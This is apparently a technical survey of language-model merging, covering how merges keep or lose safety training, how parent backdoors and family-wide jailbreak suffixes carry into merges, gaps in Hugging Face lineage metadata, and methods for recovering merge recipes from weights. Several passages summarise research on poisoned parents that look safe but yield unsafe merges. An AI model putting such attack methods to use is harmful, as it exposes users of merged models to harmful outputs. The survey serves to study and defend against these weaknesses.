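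The WMDP scores barely moved, and the first and last rows of the table suggest why. Gemma's base model scored 56.2 and its instruct model 56.4, so instruction training had not removed the hazardous knowledge and there was no removal for merging to weaken. Qwen's instruct model scored slightly lower than its base, and its merges scored up to 4.1 points above the instruct model. Neither benchmark directly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The safety tests also covered only two models, so the size of the drop may not apply to other merges.

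Instruct models tend to be overconfident, and mixing in some of the base model partly corrects this. Gemma-3-12B with an instruct weight of 0.4 answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 39.8 percent for the instruct model. Its calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, fell from 0.53 to 0.22. Hu and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.5 as a simple default. At that weight, Gemma's toxicity score was within 0.1 points of the base model's.

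Hu and colleagues say that no merged model is less safe than the base, which anyone can already download. In their own results, though, every Qwen merge scored as slightly less safe than the base on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3 for the base). The difference is small enough to be chance. A bigger problem is that the argument only covers people who want an unsafe model and could use the base anyway. It doesn't apply to someone who picks a merge because one of its parents was a well-behaved instruct model.

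Hammoud and colleagues warned in 2024 that "one bad model spoils the bunch" when language models are merged. Later papers describe their finding in two ways. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, present it as evidence that one unsafe parent can make a merged model unsafe. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, add that a merged model can be unsafe even if every parent is safe. Testing the parents would be a good safeguard against the first problem but no safeguard against the second.

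Roy and colleagues argue that ordinary merging erodes safety training while leaving the usual performance measures intact. In five model families, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they merged a safety-trained model with specialists in other tasks. Their method, AlignMerge, keeps the merged model close to the safety-trained one in the directions that matter most for safe behavior. In their illustration, a step in a sensitive direction is penalized nine times as heavily as an equal step in an insensitive one. The method adds another penalty if the merged model's overall safety score falls below a chosen level. They report that models merged with AlignMerge had better safety scores than those merged with TIES and several other methods, and followed instructions at least as well as the best specialist.

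Roy and colleagues' main safety score, the Alignment Quality Index, measures how cleanly a model's internal representations of safe and unsafe prompts separate. A lower score is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many harmful answers the model gives. They also cite earlier work that found safety training changes the weights only slightly. If that is generally true, the trimming step in TIES, which keeps the largest changes, might discard part of the safety training.

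Other experiments found little harm from ordinary merging. Zhe and colleagues merged pairs of fine-tunes made from safety-trained chat models, and in their main comparison the merges gave no harmful answers to plain harmful requests. In a separate test on a standard set of harmful requests, the highest rate for any model family was 0.04, apparently meaning 4 percent, judging by the paper's definition. Li and colleagues measured how often three pairs of models and their merges gave harmful answers. The Llama 2 parents did so 3.1 and 8.1 percent of the time, and their merge 1.9 percent. The rates for the Llama 3 parents were 1.0 and 1.9 percent, and 3.1 percent for their merge. The rates for the Mistral parents were 25.0 and 21.9 percent, and 24.0 percent for their merge.

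The number of parents with safety training probably explains most of this disagreement. In the merges by Zhe and colleagues, every fine-tune started from the same chat model, so the safety training was part of θ₀ and no mixing weight could dilute it. Li and colleagues merged a chat model with a separately instruction-trained model, so each parent had its own training. Hu and colleagues mixed in a model with no safety training, and safety scores collapsed. The explanation is less convincing for Roy and colleagues, who also started from an instruction-trained model. It fits their results only if the specialists had lost some of their safety training before the merge.

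### Weaknesses of the base model

All the parents inherit a weakness of the base model, so the mixing weights do not dilute it. It can disappear only if the task vectors counteract it. If only one parent has a repair, the merge dilutes that repair just as it would dilute a backdoor.

Fine-tunes of one base model usually have linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng cite research which found that models with this property also tend to work in similar ways internally. This makes an attack on one fine-tune more likely to work on its siblings and their merges.

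Zhe and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks. They made five fine-tunes of each of six chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-7B-it, for general instructions, programming and math. They then merged each chat model's fine-tunes in all ten possible pairs. The attack was a string of text added to the request, and for each pair they prepared it using merges of the other three fine-tunes.

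The six families of merges gave harmful answers to between 61.3 percent (Llama 2 13B) and 89.1 percent (DeepSeek 7B) of requests with the attack string. Without it, the rate was zero. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers built the merges with six methods, including TIES, DARE-TIES and linear averaging, and the attack's success rate stayed between 58.2 and 67.5 percent at ordinary 16-bit precision. Storing the weights at lower precision made little difference. The strings were much less effective on merges from a different chat model, which supports the view that the weakness is specific to the family.

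Zhe and colleagues also tested a defense by Hammoud and colleagues that chooses the mixing weights with safety in mind. It lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 points. That makes sense, because changing the proportions of the parents can't remove a flaw they all share.

The experiment doesn't settle how much merging itself contributes. On unmerged fine-tunes, the attack succeeded only 27 to 51 percent of the time. Zhe and colleagues attribute the weakness to the shared starting model in most of the paper, but when they discuss the unmerged fine-tunes, they say it arises primarily from merging. The lower success rate has at least two other possible explanations. They had prepared the attack on merges, so it may suit merges better. Averaging can also bring models closer to their common starting point, because the average of two equally long but unrelated task vectors is shorter than either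 one. The merge may then keep more of the starting model's weakness than its parents do.

The six starting models had already been through safety training, so the results can't show whether the weakness came from that training or from the pretrained model underneath. The source affects where a search should begin, because a weakness from the chat model's own training exposes only that model's descendants, while one from the pretrained model also exposes every other fine-tune of it.

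### Unsafe merges of parents reported as safe

Li and colleagues altered pairs of parents in three model families. They reported that the parents stayed about as safe as before, but that the merged models gave harmful answers to between 71.9 and 85.4 percent of harmful requests. The table compares this claim with the rates of harmful answers they reported for each model.

| Family | Parent 1, before and after | Parent 2, before and after | Merge of the altered parents |
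|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% → 26.3% | 8.1% → 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% → 23.3% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0% → 23.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% | 85.4% |

Three of the six altered parents were clearly less safe than the originals, with harmful requests succeeding 20 to 23 points more often. Only the other three fit the description "comparable". All six also scored 5 to 16 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing them carefully with the originals would have raised suspicion about most of them, but someone who expected about a quarter of harmful requests to succeed, as with the unaltered Mistral models, might have accepted any of the six.

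The merges were still far worse than their parents with all four merging methods that Li and colleagues tried. The rates they report may be near the upper end, because they searched for the merge settings that produced the most harmful answers unless they had fixed the settings in advance. When one Mistral parent had 90 percent of the weight, the rate dropped to 46.9 percent. Both parents contribute to this kind of flaw, so a search for affected merges has to start from the pair.

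### What ancestry alone can predict

Ancestry is most informative about weaknesses of the base model. Descent from a particular chat model was a good sign that an attack on that family would work, regardless of the merging method or fine-tunes involved. Someone who finds such a weakness can reasonably warn the users of every descendant before testing them all. The warning would be wrong for some models, since later training may have repaired the weakness, and many requests failed even on the merges that Zhe and colleagues tested.

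A lineage graph helps with lost safety training only if it also records which ancestors had that training. A merge in which every parent descends from one safety-trained model will probably still refuse most plain harmful requests. If one parent is a pretrained base without safety training, as in the merges by Hu and colleagues, a substantial loss is likely even at a weight of 10 percent. An "uncensored" parent calls for the same caution because its task vector can directly counteract the other parents' safety training.

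A merged model's ancestry shows whether it is exposed to a parent's backdoor, but not whether the backdoor still works. The merge recipe gives that parent's share, but the same 10 percent share led to success rates from 0.2 to 99.99 percent. Only a test with the trigger can show whether the backdoor works, and a clean result applies only to the tested model, because the next merge may bring the backdoor back through another parent. When a flaw comes from a combination of parents, tracing the descendants of one parent finds too many candidates and gives no reason to suspect any of them until someone identifies the other parent.

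## What merge authors declare, and how reliably

A lineage graph can support such predictions only if its edges are correct, and nearly all of them come from what authors write about their own models. Authors can declare three levels of information about a merge. A parent list names the models that were merged. A recipe adds the method, the mixing weights and the other settings. A rerunnable recipe is one whose parents are all still available, so that someone can repeat the merge.

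### What each declaration allows

Suppose that the author of F1, the backdoored fine-tune in the example family, publishes a repaired version.

If the merges M1, M2 and M3 all have parent lists, a search from F1 finds them, and their users can learn that they are exposed. The lists don't show how much of F1 each merge contains.

From the recipes for all three merges, a reader can also calculate F1's ancestor share in M3, which is 0.375. If M1's author published only a parent list, a reader could still tell from the other two recipes that M1 makes up 0.75 of M3, but F1's share of M3 could be anything up to 0.75.

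People can rebuild all three merges from the repaired F1 only if the recipes can be rerun. They would average the repaired model with F2 to get a new M1, average the new M1 with F3 to get a new M2, and then average the new M1 and M2. If F2's author has deleted F2, they can't do the first step or the two that depend on it.

Linear averages offer a way around a missing parent. Half of the old M1 is the old F1, so it is enough to exchange that half:

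θ(new M1) = θ(M1) + ½ [θ(repaired F1) − θ(F1)]

This requires both versions of F1 and its mixing weight, but not F2. For M3 the factor is 0.375 instead of ½. The same shortcut works for task arithmetic, apart from rounding. It doesn't work for TIES, because the other parents help decide which of F1's changes are kept. It works for DARE only if someone can reproduce the random dropping.

A recipe also covers only the merge. If someone has fine-tuned M2 into F4, they have to repeat that training on the new M2, which takes the original data and far more computation than a merge. NeuralBeagle14, the last model in the Mistral 7B chain, is a fine-tuned merge.

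A recipe that gives only a Hub address for F2, without a version, will use whatever files are at that address on the day of the rerun. If F1's author uploads the repair to F1's old address, the rerun will include it automatically, but it will also include any unrelated change to F2.

### The lineage fields on the Hub

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes two fields for lineage in the machine-readable metadata at the top of a model card. The "base_model" field contains one Hub address or a list of them, and merge authors should list two or more. The "base_model_relation" field gives the relationship as adapter, merge, quantized or finetune. If the author omits it, the Hub infers the relationship.

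The Hub shows a model's declared parents on its page, and visitors can filter for models that declare a particular base. The metadata lists the parents but has no field for the merge method or the mixing weights. If the author publishes that recipe, it is in the card's text or a separate file.

*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes two mergekit recipes that show how much the parent list leaves out. Both combine the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with a fine-tune called SFT-v1, using the "dare_linear" method with Llama 3.1 70B as the base.

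| | Hub lineage fields | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | "merge" | dare_linear | dare_linear |
| Weight of the DeepSeek model | no field | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of SFT-v1 | no field | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Changes kept from the DeepSeek model | no field | 30% | 100% |
| Changes kept from SFT-v1 | no field | 100% | 30% |
| Source of the tokenizer | no field | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek model |

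Rescaling is on, so weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.25 and 0.75, and the DeepSeek model has an ancestor share of about a quarter in the first merge and three quarters in the second. The two merges would have identical lineage metadata on the Hub, but a flaw in the DeepSeek model would enter the second at three times the strength.

Outsiders couldn't rerun either merge from the recipe alone. "SFT-v1" has no account name in front of it, so a program couldn't use it to download the model from the Hub. The recipes also give no random seed for the DARE step.

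The two formats also use "base_model" differently. On the Hub it means any parent, and a merge should list all of them, whereas in a mergekit recipe it means the one model that the method treats as its starting point. A program that read the recipe's line as the Hub's field would record only one of a slerp merge's two parents.

### How many models declare a parent

Horwitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 30 percent of the Hub's more than 1.5 million models specified a parent. They also found that over 60 percent had no model card, though elsewhere in the paper they put this at over 50 percent. *modelDNA* repeats the 60 percent as the share of models without documented parentage, but it is the share without a card, and over 70 percent declared no parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent to declare, and Horwitz and colleagues don't estimate how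 many.

The rate seems to have changed little as the Hub grew. Wei and colleagues extracted valid derivation links for 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models in their February 2026 data, or 29 percent. They read the Hub's tags first and then several fallback fields, including one from adapter configuration files. The two studies may have counted slightly differently, so the agreement is only approximate.

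Such figures can vary widely depending on definitions. Horwitz and colleagues found license details for only 8 percent of models. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* examined 760,460 models collected in July 2024 and found that 37.8 percent declared a machine-readable license.

When the metadata is missing, the text of the card sometimes names the base model. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, measured how often, using 2,055 test cases from a benchmark for identifying the base of a derived model. The benchmark's cards omit the metadata block, so his program collected every model address in the remaining text, in order of appearance. The correct base was among them in 54.3 percent of cases, and in those cases it was almost always the first address.

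Podstawski was testing whether the benchmark is too easy, not how well authors document their models, and his figure can't be applied to merges. Every test case has a base that the benchmark's creators already knew, which excludes models with no documentation of any kind. About 94 percent of the test cases are fine-tunes. For a merge, finding one correct parent isn't enough. The first address in a card may also belong to a parent, to the shared base or to a model that the author mentions only for comparison.

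People can judge whether one model derives from another better than a program can, but more slowly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and downloads open models, trained annotators with strong machine learning backgrounds to answer this question, among others. Their instructions were to consult the accompanying paper or code repository when necessary, because the Hub's pages didn't always settle it.

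None of these studies gives a declaration rate for merges alone. Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 declared merges, but a rate also requires the number of undeclared merges, which metadata can't provide.

Merges could be better documented than other models, because mergekit writes the recipe into the model card, where it stays unless the author deletes it. Laufer and colleagues found that later generations of models have shorter cards, which rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This may help with tracing lineage, since a generated mergekit card contains more about a merge's parents than many handwritten cards. But Hugging Face's leaderboard gave merge authors a reason to hide what they had done.

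### Missing, broken and circular references

The simplest failure is to leave out a parent. The volunteer who compiled *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, a discussion on the leaderboard, reported that the card of Lelantos-7B, a merge on the Hub, mentioned two of its parents and left the rest mostly unspecified. A partial list is in one respect worse than none, because it looks complete, while a model with no declared parents is visibly undocumented. A search for models derived from one of the unlisted parents would miss the merge without warning.

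Authors may also leave out their own intermediate models. Stalnaker extracted 53,151 chains of declared descent, and in 82.9 percent of them the owner of the last model owned no other model in the chain. He takes this mainly as a sign that people build on each other's work, but allows that some may not declare the base model when it is their own. Such omissions would matter for chains of merges, where the intermediate models often belong to the same person.

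Stalnaker could not match 2,501 base model declarations to any model, and estimated that they refer to 1,371 missing models. Their owners may have deleted them, renamed them or made them private, or the declarations may contain typos. He identified 274,104 distinct parent-child pairs, so broken references are about 1 percent as common as working ones, and a far smaller problem than undeclared parents.

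Most problems with the parent references that do exist come from names. Every model on the Hub has a permanent internal identifier, but Stalnaker found nobody who used it to refer to a parent. People use the model's address instead, which changes when the owner renames the model or the account. Stalnaker found 596 renamed models, including Blurdus-7b-v0.1, whose owner changed from 222gate to gate369. The Hub redirects old addresses to new ones, but it isn't clear how long the redirects last or what happens if somebody else takes the old name.

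In 16,477 cases the reference was only a model name, without the owner's account. Someone who writes "roberta-base" probably means the popular model from Facebook, but 39 other models in the data had the same name under different owners.

Stalnaker also found 684 loops in the declared relationships. In 675 of them a model listed itself as its base, and only nine involved more than one model. A search program can skip such self-listings, and Wei and colleagues removed them from their graph, but the model's own name may appear where the real parent's should. Repeated entries, such as one model's 64 listings of the same base, are harmless by comparison.

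These mistakes persist because nothing stops working when a declaration is wrong. Stalnaker compares model cards with the dependency files of ordinary software, which list the packages a program needs. If a developer makes a typo there, the installation fails and someone corrects it. A merged model contains everything it took from its parents, so it runs equally well whether its list of parents is correct, wrong or missing.

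Deleting a parent can prevent others from reproducing a merge, even if its author declared everything correctly. Labonne's card for Marcoro14-7B-slerp gave the full recipe, but the developers of one parent, Marcoroni-7B-v3, deleted that model. Readers can still use the recipe to calculate ancestor shares and see that Marcoro14 is exposed to flaws in its ancestors, but they can't rerun the merge unless they kept a copy of the deleted parent.

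### Lineage that other people add later

Volunteers have added some of the missing declarations. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, the user thesunday proposed listing the parents of Q-bert's MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, one of the merges in the contaminated chain, to help people trace the genealogy of merged models. Q-bert accepted the change, which gave the merge a machine-readable declaration that it had lacked when he published it.

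In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien, a member of Hugging Face's staff, also proposed adding the missing field to a model that several merges on the leaderboard used as a parent. Correcting a popular parent's metadata helps more than correcting one merge's, because all the parent's descendants trace back to the pretrained base through it.

Hugging Face also organized a sprint in which volunteers worked through a list of models and proposed the missing metadata for each. Under the guidelines in *base_model_sprint*, volunteers who were unsure could ask the author, and they were to make no change rather than add something wrong. If a model had several possible bases, they were to give priority to the most direct ancestor. This makes sense for a fine-tune of a fine-tune, where the possible bases are its parent and grandparent, but it doesn't help with a merge, whose parents are all equally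 direct. A volunteer who chose only one of them would create the kind of partial list that misleads a search.

This kind of work depends on the card's text or someone's memory, and on an author who is still around to accept the proposal. It can produce metadata from a recipe that only people can read, but it can't recover parents that an author never wrote down. The only remaining evidence of those parents is in the weights.

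### What counts as a merge

Some models recorded as merges weren't made by combining weights. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, joins a language model to an image encoder without averaging them. The likely cause is the Hub's metadata. A developer who lists both components in "base_model" is using the format the documentation prescribes for merges, and none of the four relationship types fits a model assembled from separate parts.

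The entry still helps trace flaws, since a flaw in either component can reach Eagle2.5-8B. But a program can't determine from the fields alone that such a model has no mixing weights.

The leaderboard's maintainers used a narrower definition. In the winter of 2023–24, they wrote in the thread under Hugging Face's *Announcement* that a merge combines several models without keeping their individual weights. This excluded mixtures of experts, which keep whole models side by side, and models like SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had duplicated layers of a single model. Several users objected that anything made with mergekit should count. The maintainers added a separate checkbox for hiding mixtures of experts, but it worked only for models their authors had tagged as such.

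A fine-tune of a merge counted as a merge, so that nobody could escape the label with a short training run. This is also the right rule for tracing flaws, because all of the merge's ancestors are ancestors of the fine-tune. The Hub's relationship field would label the same model a finetune. To recover its ancestors, a program has to look up the merge it was tuned from, and this works only if that merge has a complete list.

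In a third sense, "merge" means folding an adapter, a small add-on, into the full weights of the model it was trained on. The result has one parent model. One user made a fine-tune of Yi-34B this way, and the leaderboard's automatic filter labeled it a merge of several models. The maintainers didn't explain why, but the wording on the model card may have caused the error.

### When a ranking hides declared merges

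By default, the leaderboard hid every model whose author had tagged it "merge" in its metadata. The staff said this was mainly because people had filled the ranking with merges of merges, and because most visitors wanted models to use or fine-tune, for which a merge's complicated history of data and licenses is a drawback. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, the staff also told gate369 that merges were easy to contaminate by accident, because some of them descended from models that no longer existed.

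The complaint that prompted that reply shows how an author could lose visibility by tagging models honestly. gate369 had reached first place several times, but few people noticed because the models carried the tag. The same models without the tag would have appeared at the top of the default view.

Hugging Face reported that some users had removed the merge tag to get back into the main view, and it built an automatic filter that flagged any model it identified as an untagged merge. Authors could clear the flag by adding the tag. The staff called the filter "a bit aggressive". It flagged SUS-Chat-34B, which is a direct fine-tune of Yi-34B. It also flagged models that a developer had trained for Korean and said he had never submitted to the ranking.

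It also missed many merges. Users reported about 40 more models, which a maintainer flagged by hand. A volunteer, adamo1139, compiled a long list of them by reading model cards and checking each parent's parents. Several entries were merges of merges, and for a few he could say only that the model looked like a merge.

Not all of the missing tags were attempts to deceive. In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag protested that the merge Misted-7B predated the tag. The model's card gave its parents and the slerp method, so readers could tell it was a merge, but the leaderboard used the metadata. In *Please add merge tag*, a user scolded a developer whose model the leaderboard listed as pretrained, and the developer answered that the card already had the merge tags. A leaderboard can therefore mislabel a merge even when its author has tagged it correctly.

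The volunteer soon came to think that some people with merged or contaminated models had stopped disclosing how they made them. He pointed to one account whose model cards contained only default text, but he had no proof that those models were merges. The maintainer agreed that the problem was real but knew of no good way to demand more information. She also thought that hobbyists were following the example of large developers, who were sharing less and less.

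Openness could also lead directly to a penalty. DopeorNope had built mixtures of experts from fine-tuned merges and listed the models he used, which led to the flag. He told the maintainers that this felt unjust because he had only wanted to be fair and clear. They praised him for listing the models but kept the requirement.

The rule was meant to deal with merges whose lineage nobody could follow, but it gave authors a reason to make lineage harder to follow. A ranking could avoid this by rewarding disclosure, for example by hiding models that declare nothing and showing merges that come with a complete recipe. The maintainers, who were already short of time, would then have to check the recipes, because authors could invent them.

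The problem continued after Hugging Face changed the benchmarks. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that some authors had submitted models as not merged even though the models were described as merged in their own descriptions. He gave one example based on Qwen 2.5 and said there were more in the top 50. The staff asked for specific cases and promised to flag them, so the system still relied on people to report one another.

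Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, which removed that reason to conceal a merge. Licenses may give authors another reason. Of the parent-child pairs that Stalnaker identified, 24 percent had different licenses, and in nearly a third of those only the parent had a declared license. An author who offers a merge for any use can avoid questions by not listing a parent that has a noncommercial license. Stalnaker didn't ask authors about their motives, so it is unknown how often they omit a parent for this reason.

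## Recovering an undeclared recipe from the weights

People can look for a merge's undeclared parents in its weights. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so models fine-tuned from the same base stay close to it. A common measure of this closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as an arrow and gives 1 if two arrows point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. *modelDNA* reports that a heavily compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

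Identifying the parents within a family is harder, because its members are all close to one another. Task vectors provide finer evidence. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the task vectors of fine-tunes in 16 families of language models and found a median cosine of 0.0006, so separate training runs usually push the weights in almost unrelated directions. A merge that contains 30 percent of a fine-tune's task vector has therefore moved in a direction that few other models share.

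### Rebuilding a tree from distances

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes MoTHer, an early method that rebuilds a family tree of models from their weights alone. MoTHer first measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of edges between the two models. To find an edge's direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights are far from the rest. Kurtosis rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so the parent of a fine-tuned model should have the higher value. Finally, an algorithm finds the directed tree with the smallest total distance plus a penalty for edges that point the wrong way.

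MoTHer recovered 94 percent of the edges among fully fine-tuned image models that its developers had trained for the purpose. It did much worse on language models from the Hub, where tests by Li and colleagues showed that it identified the base model in only 3 of 16 families and the right direction for 74 percent of parent-child pairs.

The Witness Overlap method correctly identified which model was the parent in 95 percent of cases by using a third family member as a reference point. From the base model, two fine-tunes lie in unrelated directions, but from one fine-tune, the base and the other fine-tune lie in partly the same direction. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child.

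Neither method finds the parents of a merge. MoTHer's definition gives every model except the root exactly one parent, so for the example family it would return six edges instead of nine, and some of those six could be wrong. Suppose the task vectors of F1 and F2 are perpendicular and have length 1.

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| B and F1, B and F2 | 1 |
| F1 and F2 | 1.41 |
| M1 and B | 0.71 |
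| M1 and F1, M1 and F2 | 0.71 |

The three shortest links all connect to M1, so the shortest tree through these four models is a star with M1 at its center. Unless the direction step corrects this, M1 appears to be the parent of the models it was merged from, and F1 appears to have no descendants.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen left merges to future work, apart from one small test. They averaged pairs of unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results, and identified both parents every time. For a merge of the ImageNet and DINO models, the cosines were 0.976 and 0.192 for the parents and −0.001 for a third model. The test was easy because unrelated models have a cosine near zero, so even 0.192 stood out. Most merges on the Hub have parents from the same family, so every candidate would score close to 1.

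Li and colleagues merged pairs of sibling models using TIES and slerp. Their method placed the merge below the siblings' shared base at least 95.7 percent of the time. This identifies the base, but not which siblings were merged.

### The Model Atlas's charting rules

For the Model Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues replaced the tree with a directed acyclic graph and added rules based on how people use the Hub. Their program represents each model by the weights of about 100 neurons, which is enough for comparing distances, and goes through the models from the oldest upload to the newest. It follows four main rules:

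- **Copies have no children.** Exact duplicates and quantized copies are almost as close to the original's children as the original is, so the program doesn't allow them to be parents.
- **The earlier upload is the parent.** This replaces kurtosis as the guide to direction.
- **The pattern of distances decides between possible parents.** If models that are close in weights are also close in upload time, they are probably successive snapshots of one training run, and the program links the new model to its nearest predecessor. Otherwise they are probably siblings trained with different settings, and it links the new model to the oldest of its near neighbors.
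- **A merge keeps all its declared parents.** If a model card names the parents, the program uses those edges and doesn't predict any.

The researchers tested these rules on parts of three families, using declared relationships as the correct answers. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoTHer | 32.8 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
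| All Atlas rules | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| Without the rule for quantized copies | 70.6 | 36.6 | 84.9 |
| Without the rule for merges | 77.0 | 76.6 | 84.9 |

Removing the merge rule lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, probably because merges are a small minority. The rule relies on popular merging programs having written the parents into the model card, so it recovers nothing from the weights. If the author deleted that text, the merge is assigned a single parent. Horwitz and colleagues describe finding several parents as a largely unexplored problem.

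### Reading the same positions in every model

Two independent researchers, Muhammad Awais Bin Adil and Saad Aamir, took up that problem in July 2026 with *modelDNA*, a tool that compares small samples of weights, called fingerprints. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

For each weight matrix, the tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. It chooses the blocks with a random number generator whose starting value depends only on a fixed seed, the matrix's role in the network and its layer, so any two models with matching shapes are sampled at the same positions. A merge formula applies to each position separately, so a linear merge's sample mixes its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full merge mixes the full parents. The recipe can therefore be estimated from about 500,000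 weights per matrix.

*modelDNA* treats the differences between a linear mixture and a TIES, DARE or slerp merge as noise that makes the fit less exact without shifting the estimated mixing weights. This is reasonable for DARE but less certain for TIES, which favors parents with large changes. None of the published tests used plain TIES.

### Why the mixing weights have to sum to one

The tool writes the merge as a mixture of the base model and n candidate parents:

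θ(merge) = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + αₙθₙ

The usual way to find the α values is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. *modelDNA* reports that this fails in practice when the candidates are related.

When two parents are very similar, very different recipes can fit the merged weights almost equally well. Suppose the base has length 1, and the parents' task vectors are equally long and perpendicular both to the base and to each other. If the parents have a cosine similarity of 0.999, each task vector has a length of about 0.032. If the true mixing weights are 0.5 and 0.5, using 0.9 and 0.1 instead gives a model that differs from the true merge by 0.018, less than 2 percent of its length.

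The tool adds the condition that all the α values, including the base's, sum to 1. Normalized linear merges meet this condition, and so does task arithmetic when the base is counted. It means that α₀ = 1 − α₁ − … − αₙ, and substituting this into the formula gives

θ(merge) − θ₀ = α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ

The left side is now the merge's own task vector, which has a length of 0.022 in the example. The wrong recipe still misses by 0.018, but that is 80 percent of the vector's length. If the coefficients did not have to sum to 1, an extra term (α₀ + α₁ + … + αₙ − 1)θ₀ would remain on the right. The base is so much longer than the task vectors that a 1 percent error in the sum would add an error almost half as long as the merge's task vector.

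The condition number expresses the same improvement as a ratio. It compares how strongly the squared error reacts to the most noticeable change in the mixing weights and to the least noticeable change of the same size. With the base and both parents as candidates, it is about 9,000 for the original weights and 1 after the subtraction. When the task vectors are perpendicular, each mixing weight can even be calculated separately:

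αᵢ = (τ(merge) · τᵢ) / ‖τᵢ‖²

The subtraction removes the large common part, which would otherwise dominate both the calculation and the measure of fit. It adds no information about each parent's share of the merge.

The three-weight example from the first section shows the whole procedure. Suppose the tool sampled only the first and third weights. The linear average differs from the base by 0.15 and 0.1 at those positions, A by 0.4 and −0.2, and B by −0.1 and 0.4. This gives two equations:

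0.4α(A) − 0.1α(B) = 0.15

−0.2α(A) + 0.4α(B) = 0.1

The only solution is 0.5 for each parent, which is the recipe, and the second weight wasn't needed.

The method works only if the parents have different task vectors, and some do not. Li and colleagues found three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from three different accounts, whose task vectors had cosines of 0.9999 or more. Fitting could therefore not identify which of the three went into a merge. The tool warns users when two candidates' task vectors have a correlation above 0.95.

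### Telling a merge from a sibling

Least squares returns mixing weights for any list of candidates, even if the model isn't a merge. The tool therefore calculates the gain, which is the fraction of the best single candidate's error that a mixture removes. The gain is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune that is only a sibling of the candidates, so the tool calls a model a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

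*modelDNA* attributes the 0.25 to chance, but averaging may also contribute, because it brings two siblings closer to their base and therefore to every other member of the family. If all the task vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other, mixing two siblings gives a gain of 0.13 for a third sibling that contains neither.

The margin between 0.25 and 0.4 is narrow. A fine-tuned merge like NeuralBeagle14 could fall below 0.30 if the later training was long enough, and the tool would then not identify it as a merge.

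### Three models with known ancestry

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public.

| Model | Published ancestry | Estimated mixing weights | Gain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Slerp of two fine-tunes, varying by layer | 0.644 / 0.356 | 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE-TIES, 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.371 / 0.347 / 0.291 | 0.219 | Ambiguous |
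| AlphaMonarch-7B | Direct descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 on Monarch-7B | About 0 | Single parent |

NeuralPipe's recipe changes the mixing weight along the 32 layers. The weight for the attention matrices passes through 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 at evenly spaced points, and the weight for the MLP matrices (the other main part of each layer) follows the opposite curve. The tool also estimated the weights separately for each layer. Its estimates for attention had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve and a largest error of 0.048. For the MLP matrices, the correlation was 0.970, and the estimates visibly deviated from the curve only at the first layer, where the two parents are nearly identical and no method could separate them.

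The overall fit gives 0.644 and 0.356, but both published curves give each parent exactly half when averaged over the layers. The fit probably gives more influence to layers where fine-tuning changed the weights most, so its overall figures aren't simply the parents' shares. For a merge that varies by layer, the separate estimates are more informative.

For Monarch-7B, the tool's estimates were close to the actual recipe, and it correctly estimated the base model's share as near zero, but it still labeled the model ambiguous. DARE randomly drops 40 percent of the weight changes here, which adds noise about 0.8 times as large as the changes. Two of the parents also had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987. Lowering the threshold to include Monarch would risk labeling ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

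With AlphaMonarch-7B, the result depended on the candidate list. When the list contained Monarch and two unrelated candidates, the tool put all the weight on Monarch. When it contained grandparents but not Monarch, the tool spread the weight among them, with 0.44 on one. The gain was too low to label the model a merge, but someone who looked only at the mixing weights could mistake them for the model's recipe.

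### Several recipes for the same weights

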